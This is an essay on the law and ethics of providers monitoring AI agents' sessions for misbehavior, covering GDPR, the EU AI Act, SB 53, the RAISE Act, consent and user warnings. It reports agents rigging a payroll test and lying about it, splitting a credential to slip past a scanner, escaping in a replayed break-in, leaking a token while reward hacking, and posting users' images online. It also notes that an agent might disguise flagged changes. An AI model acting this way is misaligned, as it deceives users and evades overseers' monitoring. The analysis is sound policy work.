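
Even when monitoring is lawful, a transcript can be poor evidence against an employee. The agent's reasoning might include "The user only cares that the test passes," which a hurried manager could mistake for the accountant's view. The alert may also be false. The ICO says workers should be able to see the results of monitoring and explain or challenge them. Here, that means showing the accountant the transcript as well as the alert.

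Employers also have a practical reason to keep alerts out of disciplinary files. An accountant who expects a reprimand has good reason to let a paused session continue without checking it, or to do the next repair on a personal account that the employer can't see. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026) describes 66 interviews that three Anthropic researchers conducted at 58 of the company's US business customers. According to TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, the researchers found that imposing AI from above can raise fears of surveillance, and that resistance from experts can leave companies with abandoned or fragile automations. The interviews covered only companies that had kept using Claude, so they may understate the problem.

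## Do AI safety laws call for this monitoring, and for telling users about it?

AI safety laws give the largest developers good reason to monitor their models, and developers must report the worst failures to the authorities. But the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require a provider to tell users that it reads their sessions to check the model. Privacy law still applies, so a provider can't use these acts to justify omitting this purpose from its privacy notice.

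Monitoring a model, reporting to an authority and informing the user are separate duties. A company could monitor every session and report every serious failure on time without telling the user about either.

| Law | Must the provider watch the model? | Must it report to an authority? | Must it tell users about the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, in practice from December 2027 | Yes, serious incidents | No |
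| AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Yes, but it can choose how | Yes, serious incidents | No |
| SB 53 | Only as far as its own published framework promises | Yes, normally within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Only as far as its own published framework promises | Yes, normally within 72 hours | No |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of some products. An agent that assigns shifts based on employees' past behavior would be high-risk because the list covers that use, but one that repairs a payroll program probably wouldn't be.

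The provider of such a system must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing data about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under the European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the system must also be able to log events automatically, partly to support that monitoring. Such a log can reveal much less than a transcript. For example, it could record that the agent changed a shift at 2:05 p.m. without keeping the sick note that explained the change.

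The employer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, warn the provider about risks and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives. That notice is about the system that assigns the shifts, so the employer could give it without mentioning that anyone checks the system for misbehavior. The Act allows national laws that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. German works councils therefore keep their say over monitoring technology.

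Most of these requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. It left the article on post-market monitoring in place but postponed the one that defines high-risk systems, so the monitoring duty doesn't cover any systems yet. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

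An employer could also make the monitor itself high-risk by changing its purpose. The high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't fit that description because OpenAI built it to check agents. But a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take over the provider's legal duties. From December 2027, an employer that used the alerts to rate its accountants would risk taking on those duties. Opening one alert to correct the payroll probably wouldn't make the monitor high-risk.

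### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This general duty has applied since August 2, 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't postpone it.

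The accountant already knows that the coding agent is an AI. A colleague who gets an email from the agent asking about overtime may not, and this rule would help that colleague. Lawmakers set a deadline for the notice but didn't include monitoring in it, so the colleague still wouldn't know that a second AI model may read the reply to check on the first.

### The most advanced models and the Code of Practice

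A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which almost certainly includes the models behind the leading agents. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later.

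The Act doesn't specify how to look for these risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides much of the detail. The Code is voluntary, as the chapter's chairs point out in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, and providers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code.

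ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists post-market monitoring among the Code of Practice's methods for analyzing risk, alongside testing and modeling. Under the Code, signatories gather information after release about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If they run products built on their own model, such as ChatGPT and Codex, they must monitor the model inside those products.

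The Code then lists example methods that signatories must consider but don't have to adopt. Several don't involve reading anyone's session, such as collecting users' feedback and paying outsiders to find faults. Another is monitoring parts of a model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought, which is very close to what OpenAI's monitor does. The Code also lists logging and analyzing inputs and outputs in a "privacy-preserving" way. A system like Clio, which shows analysts only patterns, would fit that description well. The Code doesn't describe what users should be told about these methods.

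The Code is about large-scale harm, so one rigged payroll test is relevant mainly as evidence that the model tends to deceive people. A provider could gather that evidence from a sample of sessions with the names removed, and wouldn't have to warn the accountant that payroll is wrong. The Code therefore supports monitoring to study how models behave more than monitoring to protect the person whose session it is, and study is the harder purpose to justify under data-protection law.

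Serious incidents under the Act involve actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If an agent altered a payroll test and someone caught the change before payday, that would hardly qualify. Sending the salary file to a stranger might, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

The 2026 amendments also affect where the accountant in Dublin can complain. With some exceptions, they make the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model. The accountant would complain to the AI Office if an OpenAI agent hid the fact that it was an AI, but would still go to the data-protection authority if OpenAI hid its monitoring.

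### Does deception by a model count as an incident in the United States?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

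Neither law requires a developer to run a monitor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. One subject is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Another is how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework doesn't have to cover monitoring of customers' sessions.

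However, a developer is bound by what it promises in its framework. If it writes that it monitors every agent and then leaves out one interface, it may be violating its own framework. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less monitoring or to describe it more vaguely.

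Deception by a model can be a critical safety incident under both laws, even if nobody gets hurt. It qualifies only if the model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and does so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

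The agent in the payroll case lied to the accountant, not to its developer, and didn't interfere with any monitor. The incident was also far from catastrophic, so these laws wouldn't require anyone to report it to either state.

OpenAI's agent that split a credential in two to get past a scanner is a harder case. It used a deceptive technique against one of its developer's controls, but it was only trying to get other systems' answers, which is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. A regulator could still argue that a model able to hide things from a scanner is more likely to escape control in a dangerous setting. "Materially increased" leaves a lot of room for judgment, and the developer makes that judgment first.

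California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts this with New York's 72-hour deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can start once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In both states, an imminent danger of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

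A flag alone usually wouldn't justify such a belief, because so many flags can be wrong. A person or more thorough software has to review the session. New York's short deadline therefore gives providers a reason to open suspicious sessions sooner. OpenAI's rule that customers' flagged sessions don't "routinely" go to its reviewers allows this, and a suspected incident would be an obvious exception.

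The user may learn nothing from the report. It must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public-records laws. They will publish only anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

California's AI safety law requires developers to tell employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents about their rights as whistleblowers. Developers can either display a notice and give it to new staff, or send a notice every year that each employee must acknowledge. The law has no similar requirement for notifying people whose sessions a developer monitors.

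### Does a legal duty to monitor replace consent?

A provider might argue that it doesn't need to ask or tell users about monitoring its models because the law requires the monitoring and users can't veto it. The provider is largely right about asking, since the GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent when this is necessary to meet a legal obligation.

But that obligation has to come from EU or member state law, so neither SB 53 nor a voluntary code can supply it for a user in Dublin. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks could, but it leaves the method open, so the provider would have to show that it needed to read customers' sessions to comply. That is plausible for a sample of sessions, but much less so for a check on every payroll repair.

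A provider can usually rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, so it doesn't need to argue that the law requires the monitoring. The advantage of that argument is that users have no right to object to processing the law requires. A regulator would have good reason to be skeptical of a provider that claimed a legal duty for more monitoring than the law requires.

In the United States, the argument matters most when a model runs inside another company's app, where California may require everyone's consent. SB 53 would be a weak defense there because it doesn't require a developer to read anyone's messages. It also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, as does the RAISE Act.

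Even if AI safety laws required this monitoring, providers would still have to tell users about it. The accountant's employer is legally required to report salaries to the tax office and needs nobody's permission to do so, but its privacy notice must still tell staff that the tax office receives their data. Similarly, a provider with a legal duty to monitor would have to state the purpose of the monitoring and give that duty as its legal basis. The GDPR makes an exception for people whose data comes from someone else, such as the 200 employees, where a law expressly provides for obtaining the data. However, the AI Act does not expressly require providers to collect the contents of their customers' files.

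The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act didn't change this. Under the amended Act, data-protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's duties. The amendments added one exception for sensitive data, such as health or union membership, but it covers only detecting and correcting bias. Even then, the provider must keep the data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. A provider checking whether its agent cheats can't use that exception to process the union dues in a payroll file.

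The lawmakers took the same approach to misuse. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban can also cover systems not intended for this, unless the provider takes reasonable safety measures. The lawmakers list detecting abuse as one such measure, and say that methods for following up misuse must comply fully with privacy and data-protection law. If a provider must obey that law when it looks for people making such images, it would be strange to excuse the provider from it when checking a payroll test.

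### Can a safety framework or a system card serve as the notice?

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. California and New York both accept one in place of the transparency report they require at release, but only for that requirement. The report covers things like the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers don't have to disclose in it how long they keep a user's files, who may read them or how the user can object.

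Developers may also black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Blacking out the details of a monitor makes sense because they could help someone evade it. A privacy notice can omit those details too, but it must still state the purpose of the monitoring.

The bigger problem is that the accountant is unlikely to read a system card. Under the European transparency guidelines, people shouldn't have to search for this information. Someone using a payroll company's app may not know which model it runs on. The report must include a way to contact the developer, so the accountant could ask about monitoring, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to reply.

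These documents can still be more candid than the notices. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, for example, is more candid about research. A short privacy notice would work better than either document alone if it stated both purposes, warning users and studying the model, and linked to the overview.

A public document could do more for the 200 employees. A provider that relies on the GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort must still make the information public. A system card could help it do so if the card says plainly that the monitor reads files about people who never used the agent, and gives the other details the GDPR requires. Most of the employees would never see the card, but one who had heard about the agent could look it up.

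## Does the purpose change what consent is needed?

The law rarely requires a provider to get consent before checking its model's conduct, but the provider may still have an ethical duty to ask. A provider can justify not asking if it checks the session to protect the user and uses the results only for that purpose. Not asking is harder to justify when researchers study the session, and harder still when the provider trains a model on it. There is little justification if the provider can use the findings against the user.

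### The case for asking less

A provider can argue that monitoring for the model's misbehavior is like an airline checking its engines because they might fail. Nobody expects the airline to ask passengers first. Monitoring for misuse is more like searching passengers' bags because a passenger might be dangerous, which passengers may resent. When the provider monitors for misbehavior, the payroll accountant isn't under suspicion and gets a warning if the agent has rigged the test. A false alarm usually takes up some of the accountant's time but doesn't cause them to lose their account.

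The check also protects people who have no say in whether the accountant uses an agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July break-in at Hugging Face with its newer monitors on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. That was an internal test, but if every customer could refuse monitoring, strangers would bear part of the risk.

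If users refuse monitoring, the provider could also miss failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that laboratory tests can't reveal every problem because some appear only in the full variety of real use. People with sensitive files have the most reason to opt out, and failures in their work may do the most damage.

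Suppose agents run 100,000 payroll sessions and 900,000 others. They rig a test in 1 of every 1,000 payroll sessions and 1 of every 10,000 others, which makes 190 rigged tests per million sessions. If people opt out of monitoring for 80 percent of the payroll sessions and 10 percent of the others, the provider sees 101 rigged tests in 830,000 sessions. It then estimates about 122 per million, more than a third too low.

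But the provider would still have 20,000 payroll sessions, with about 20 rigged tests among them, and could give those sessions extra weight to correct its estimate. That correction works only if the users who stayed resemble those who left. Sheahan's own research used only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and still found many kinds of failure.

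Opt-outs are therefore a bigger problem for warnings than for research. If the accountant's session isn't monitored, nobody can warn the accountant about misbehavior in it, and the 200 employees whose pay depends on the test lose that protection too.

### The case for asking just as much

The airline comparison is flawed because mechanics don't open the luggage to check the engines, but a misbehavior monitor reads the same instructions and salary file as a misuse monitor. Anyone who reviews the session sees the same salaries whichever monitor flagged it.

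Monitoring for the model's faults can require closer scrutiny of the user than other monitoring does. Sheahan had AI models search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with those signs were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user reacted with surprise and annoyance after a spreadsheet macro written by ChatGPT deleted entire rows. This is a clever way to find errors that nobody reports, but it requires software to judge how upset people are, which a scan for payroll fraud wouldn't need.

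The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about homes in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco had prosecuted a man for refusing to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Court thought it would be strange to give people full protection only when the authorities suspected them of a crime. It required a warrant when a resident refused, but because of the inspections' purpose, it let judges approve them for a whole area without evidence against any particular home. The ruling doesn't bind private companies, but its reasoning applies well to monitoring, since an innocent person shouldn't have less privacy than a suspect.

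If the accountant's consent were the main safeguard, the 200 employees would have no protection. They would benefit more if the provider masked their names, deleted the file quickly and limited how it used the results.

### Changing only the purpose

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy. Patients keep their privacy when they describe their symptoms to a doctor, but lose it if the doctor tells their employer. Nissenbaum describes every flow by five parameters, which the table applies to the payroll session.

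| Parameter | In the payroll session |
|---|---|
| Sender | The accountant, directly and through the agent |
| Recipient | The provider's monitoring software, and sometimes its staff |
| Subject | The accountant and the 200 employees |
| Type of information | Work instructions and salaries |
| Conditions on the flow | The accountant accepted terms that mention monitoring for misuse |

If only the purpose changes, from catching a dishonest accountant to catching a cheating agent, the first four rows stay the same, because purpose isn't one of the five parameters. The last row becomes a problem, because terms that mention only misuse by users no longer describe what the provider does. The provider can fix that by telling the accountant about the new purpose, without asking for consent.

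Nissenbaum left purpose out, but is "increasingly persuaded" that it may be necessary to add a parameter for how the recipient uses the information, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged. One reason is that a company can acquire another company's data by buying that company, even if strict rules would have limited any transfer between the two.

A new purpose also tends to mean new recipients. Nissenbaum identifies recipients by their role, so a fraud investigator and a researcher who studies cheating agents are different recipients even if they work in the same building.

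Nissenbaum doesn't automatically reject a practice that breaks with custom. She weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, which makes treatment worse. Similarly, an accountant who worries that other people will read the session might not tell the agent that an overtime dispute involves a colleague's sick leave, and the agent might then get the repair wrong.

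A warning about the rigged test does well on all three counts. It helps the accountant and the employees, respects what the accountant asked for, and makes the payroll more accurate. A research study mainly helps future users, so its justification depends more on safeguards. Nissenbaum wouldn't let consent alone settle either case, because she criticizes the idea that a company respects privacy whenever it notifies people and lets them refuse.

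In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 300 American ChatGPT users each rate 30 short scenarios in which an outside organization received a user's ChatGPT conversations. The purpose of the sharing, which ranged from personalized advertising to studying the risks of AI, made no detectable difference to how appropriate participants found it.

Notice did affect the scores. On a 100-point scale, scenarios in which the user wasn't informed scored about 4 points lower than those in which the user was asked for consent. Scenarios in which the user was informed but not asked scored less than half a point lower, too little to distinguish from chance. So users seem to care more about being told than about being asked, and a good purpose doesn't remove the need to tell them.

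The survey is weak evidence about misbehavior monitoring, though. Four points is a small effect, and the average rating was only about 38, so people disliked most of the scenarios. No scenario described a provider checking its own product or warning the user about a mistake. Tran and colleagues also found no effect from who received the data, whereas Nissenbaum cites two earlier studies in which people were sensitive to all five parameters. Seven details changed in each scenario, so some respondents may have stopped reading closely.

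### Quality checks and research in medicine

Medicine has long had to decide when learning from people requires their consent. US federal rules define research by its aim of producing knowledge that applies beyond the case at hand. Research on patients usually needs approval from an ethics board and the patients' informed consent, with exceptions for some low-risk studies. A hospital that checks whether its staff follow hygiene rules usually doesn't ask each patient for consent.

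University of Illinois OPRS's *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance* says that the federal rules don't apply to projects that only improve care and collect data on the change for clinical, practical or administrative purposes. If an investigator later expands such a project into research, it then needs ethics review. On this approach, a live check that warns the accountant would count as quality improvement, and a published study of why agents rig tests would count as research. A provider that started with the check and later wanted to study the stored sessions would have to stop and get ethics approval first.

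Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, reject a sharp line between research and ordinary care. They argue that the boundary is fuzzy and that burdening only research with oversight gives hospitals a reason to make their projects less rigorous so that they don't count as research. They point out that concerns about research oversight almost stopped the expansion of a project that saved thousands of lives by preventing bloodstream infections in intensive care.

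Under their alternative, hospitals would judge each activity by how it affects patients' rights, treatment, privacy and other interests, whatever its label. Patients would have a duty to contribute to low-risk learning, such as reviews of records with the names removed, because they benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier patients. Hospitals would still have to tell patients what they were studying, and would need express consent for riskier activities, such as a trial of an experimental device.

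Kass and Faden also think research ethics has relied too heavily on consent as a way of showing respect. *Genomic testing in healthcare* reports that they want hospitals to involve patients in decisions about learning, be open about it, and account for whether they put the results into practice. An AI provider could give a similar account by reporting which failures it found in users' sessions and what it fixed.

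Their criticism of the sharp line fits AI monitoring well, because one flag can both alert the accountant and add to a count of how often the model cheats. The duty to contribute is harder to apply here. Faden, Kass and colleagues base it on everyone's shared interest in good, affordable health care, while an AI provider may use what it learns to get ahead of its competitors. The accountant does benefit from what the provider learned from earlier users' failed sessions. Still, the provider would have a better claim to users' help if it published its findings so that other developers could fix the same problem.

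Brody and Miller argue in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships* (2013) that hospitals can learn from care without giving up the distinction between research and practice, and that critics of the distinction overlook the relationship between doctor and patient. A doctor is supposed to put the patient first, while an investigator also wants to answer a research question. The same conflict could arise with agents. A monitor built to protect the accountant should stop a cheating agent at once, but a researcher might learn more by letting it continue.

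### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to see whether this would change the users' moods. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive words. The results appeared in the journal PNAS in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review.

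The researchers wrote in their article that software had analyzed the posts, so that "no text was seen by the researchers", and that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy, as quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment*. But the policy didn't mention research until Facebook added the word after the experiment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about this omission.

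Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that the federal research rules didn't prevent the researchers from using Facebook's data, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

An AI provider might well use the same two defenses, that only software reads the sessions and that users accepted the terms. The Facebook case suggests that many people won't find them sufficient. Facebook's experiment was worse than transcript research because it changed what people saw, while a study of stored sessions changes nothing for the accountant. But it was also milder, because Facebook's software only counted emotional words and a misbehavior monitor reads the entire salary file.

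The controversy also showed a problem with making consent depend on publication. KevinMD (2014) argued that nobody would have objected if Facebook had run the experiment only for internal use, and that treating published research differently creates odd incentives. Fiske and Hauser point out in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that companies constantly and invisibly experiment on people, whose only protection is user agreements they typically don't read.

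It makes more sense to base the consent standard on what happens to the user's data than on whether the research is published. If only published research required consent, a provider could study how its agents cheat without asking users, as long as it kept the results secret. The requirement would fall only on providers that share their findings, even though other developers and the public need to know about these failures.

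### Checks, research and training

Faden, Kass and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp later proposed matching consent to risk. According to Newswise, one tier would require specific notice and a chance to decline, and the strictest would require written consent for research that might harm patients' interests. They thought even the lower tiers would be acceptable only in a health system with mature ethical safeguards. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* adds that Faden and colleagues would have committees decide when individual consent is necessary and notify the public when hospitals go ahead without it.

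A similar scale would work for agent sessions:

| Use of the payroll session | Closest medical comparison | Consent that seems appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A live check that can warn the accountant | Double-checking a prescription | None, if the accountant knows about the check |
| Alignment research on stored transcripts | A study of patients' records | A chance to decline, or express consent if staff read identifiable sessions |
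| Training a model on flagged sessions | Using a patient's tissue to develop a product | Express consent |

The live check needs the least consent because the accountant benefits from it and the provider can delete the session soon afterward. A provider could still let users refuse the check, except where it guards against attacks on other people's systems.

An opt-out is usually enough for research, and Sheahan's study used one. If researchers want to read an identifiable session in full, they can ask the accountant for consent, but they would still need to remove the employees' details.

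Training is different because the provider can't easily remove one session's influence from a finished model, and the model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Withdrawing consent after training would therefore do little for the accountant. The provider can often avoid the problem by recreating the failure with an invented salary file and training on that instead.

A flag for the agent's misbehavior is also a poor reason to override a user's choice about training. Anthropic lets users opt out of training, but makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. That exception makes sense for misuse, because otherwise an attacker could opt out and stop the company from learning to recognize the attack. But if flags for the agent's misbehavior also triggered the exception, a user would lose the choice because the agent had cheated, or because the monitor had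 wrongly flagged it.

### When the monitor finds a user's crime

Suppose the monitor compares the rigged payroll test with the salary file and detects that 12 of the 200 employees are paid into the accountant's own bank account. While checking whether the agent cheated, the provider seems to have found evidence of fraud by the accountant.

Something similar happened in Sheahan's research. A user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Software flagged the conversation because its pleas looked like signs of distress in the user. Sheahan called this "a fortunate catch" and said OpenAI would treat a real scam as misuse and might act against the user's account. A search for users in distress could therefore have led to a penalty for the user it found.

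Governments have also reused records they collected for other purposes. Nissenbaum describes how US agencies began comparing lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to find people claiming benefits while employed. In 1984, Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the federal health department, defended the practice as necessary to find waste and fraud. John Shattuck, who had directed the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, called it a serious threat to individual rights. In 1988, Congress allowed the matching to continue but required agencies to verify a match independently and let people contest it before cutting their benefits.

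A provider could choose among several rules:

| Rule | What happens to the suspected payroll fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict wall | Nobody passes it on | The provider would stay silent even about a threat to someone's life |
| Wall with an emergency exception | Nobody passes it on, because no one is in physical danger | Some real crimes go unpunished |
| Exception for serious crimes | A reviewer checks it and may pass it on | The provider can stretch the meaning of "serious" |
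| Full sharing | It goes to the misuse team like any other finding | Every check on the agent is also a search of the user |

The argument for full sharing is serious. If the person who was asked for a gift card lost their savings, OpenAI would find it hard to explain to them that it had noticed the scam but done nothing because it was looking for something else. The accountant's employer could make much the same complaint about the 12 invented employees.

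However, the provider normally runs a misuse monitor on the same sessions, so a wall hides only the crimes that this monitor misses. The wall also keeps the misbehavior system's deeper investigation from becoming a more intrusive search of the user. An investigating agent that runs the payroll program and reads network logs to find out what the monitored agent did could learn far more about the accountant than an ordinary misuse scan.

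Aviation has a well-tested wall of this kind. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and studies the reports for safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes. Unlike pilots, who choose to file these reports, the accountant has no choice about what a monitor detects, and so arguably deserves at least as much protection.

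The wall with an emergency exception fits best with monitoring done without asking for consent. The provider would report a credible plan to kill someone but leave payroll fraud to its misuse monitor and the employer's auditors. A provider that finds this too lenient could add an exception for serious crimes, if it defined them in advance, had a person verify each case and let the user respond before any penalty. If the provider reports everything it finds, it can no longer justify asking for less consent by saying that the user isn't under suspicion.

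## What should users be told, and when?

Providers should tell users, before they start, that software checks the agent's conduct as well as the user's. If the software flags the agent's work, the provider should normally tell the user at once, with enough detail to check what the agent did. When an agent leaks personal data, people who never used it may also have to be warned. Providers can do all this without revealing how their monitors catch misbehavior.

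### After a flag

A provider that suspects a user of planning a crime may have good reason not to tell them, because a warning could give them time to hide evidence or prompt them to act sooner. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's systems flag conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and human reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police.

This reason mostly disappears when the suspected misbehavior is the agent's. The payroll accountant is usually the best person to correct an altered test, but may not notice it without help. In Sheahan's study of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's AI judges found some failures that users apparently could not perceive. A rigged test is similarly easy to miss because it makes a wrong result look right.

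Sometimes the provider can't tell whether the agent cheated or the accountant asked it to. The provider can still report that the agent changed the stored answer, without mentioning any fraud investigation. If even that would tip off a suspect, the provider could warn the employer first.

In ChatGPT and Codex, a user whose chat pauses can usually open "Review findings" and read OpenAI's explanation. The more specific the explanation is, the more it helps. If it said only "The agent may have made a destructive change," the accountant would have to check every file. A better message would be "At 2:05 p.m. the agent changed the expected overtime total in the test from $1,240 to $1,180. You had not asked for this. The change is already saved." The accountant could check that in a minute. The message needs to say that the change is already saved because the monitor may catch a change only after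 it has happened.

It would be safer to show users the explanation outside the conversation that the agent reads. If the agent learned why the monitor flagged a change, it might try a less conspicuous version when the session resumed.

### When the warning goes to another company's software

If the accountant uses a payroll company's app, OpenAI's warning goes to the app, not to the accountant. When OpenAI blocks a request before the reply starts, the app receives the web's standard "forbidden" response with the code misalignment_policy_violation. Otherwise, the error may arrive partway through the reply. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to show the available information to the user or operator responsible for the task. On its help page, OpenAI also suggests a screen where the end user can review the agent's actions.

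The accountant depends on the payroll company to follow this advice, and may hear nothing for several reasons:

- The app turns the error into "Something went wrong. Please try again."
- The app connects to OpenAI in a way that lets the monitor send alerts but not stop the session, and the payroll company hasn't set up alerts.
- The payroll company receives an alert, and its security team looks into it without telling the accountant.
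- The app uses the Chat Completions interface, which this monitor doesn't cover.

In the first case, the accountant at least knows that something failed. In the other three, the agent can report that payroll works, and the accountant has no reason to doubt it.

Even a careful payroll company may have little to pass on if it has a zero-retention contract, because the alert may come without a reason. But the contract limits only what OpenAI keeps, so the app could use its own records to show the accountant which files the agent changed. A line such as "overtime test: expected total changed" would be enough to prompt the accountant to ask why.

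OpenAI could also do more to alert customers, since its Private Safety Processing system shows that a provider can send a full alert without keeping the session. It could require developers to pass warnings on to their users as a condition of access to its most capable models.

### Is it worth reporting every flag?

Most flags may be false alarms, and people who see too many tend to stop reading them. In the earlier example with invented figures, a monitor flagged 1,090 of a million sessions, and 90 of those flags were correct. If the user in each flagged session spent five minutes checking, that would take about 91 hours in total, or roughly one hour per real case. That seems worthwhile for catching a payroll error that affects 200 people, but not for catching a misnamed folder.

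A second automated review that cleared 95 percent of the false alarms would reduce the time spent per real case to about eight minutes, but a payroll might run before that review finished. The provider could therefore send a warning immediately when the agent is about to do something hard to undo, such as paying wages or deleting records, and otherwise wait for the second review.

The wording of the warning should reflect the uncertainty, as OpenAI's help page on paused chats already does. A user who finds nothing wrong should be able to report the false alarm in one click. These reports would also give the provider some evidence of how often its monitor is wrong, though a user in a hurry might dismiss a real warning.

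### When an agent leaks personal data

Under the GDPR, accidental disclosure, loss or alteration of personal data can be a breach even if no hacker is involved. If the payroll agent sends the salary file to an outside website, the employer must report the leak to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the 200 employees is high, the employer must also tell them without undue delay. A provider that handles the file for the employer must alert the employer without undue delay.

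Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, a company becomes aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. It may investigate briefly first, so a single flag usually wouldn't start the 72-hour notification period. But an employer that left an alert about "possible unintended data transfer" unopened for a week would have trouble defending the delay.

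An agent that overwrites someone's salary has altered personal data, which can be a breach even if no data left the company. Changing the expected answer stored in a test that uses invented workers is not a breach, although real people may then get the wrong pay. An accountant using the agent would hear about that error only if the provider reports misbehavior flagged by monitoring as well as breaches.

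California's breach law is narrower. A company must notify residents if an unauthorized person has acquired, or probably has acquired, certain unencrypted information about them, such as a name with a Social Security number but not a name with a salary. The company must normally do so within 30 days of discovering the breach.

One failure can involve both cheating and a leak. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes a model that posted a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. A team that classified this only as reward hacking might never have warned the researcher.

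### The 53 leaked images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. The agents had been working in OpenAI's research environment, not for customers. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the users hadn't opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. The links weren't publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images.

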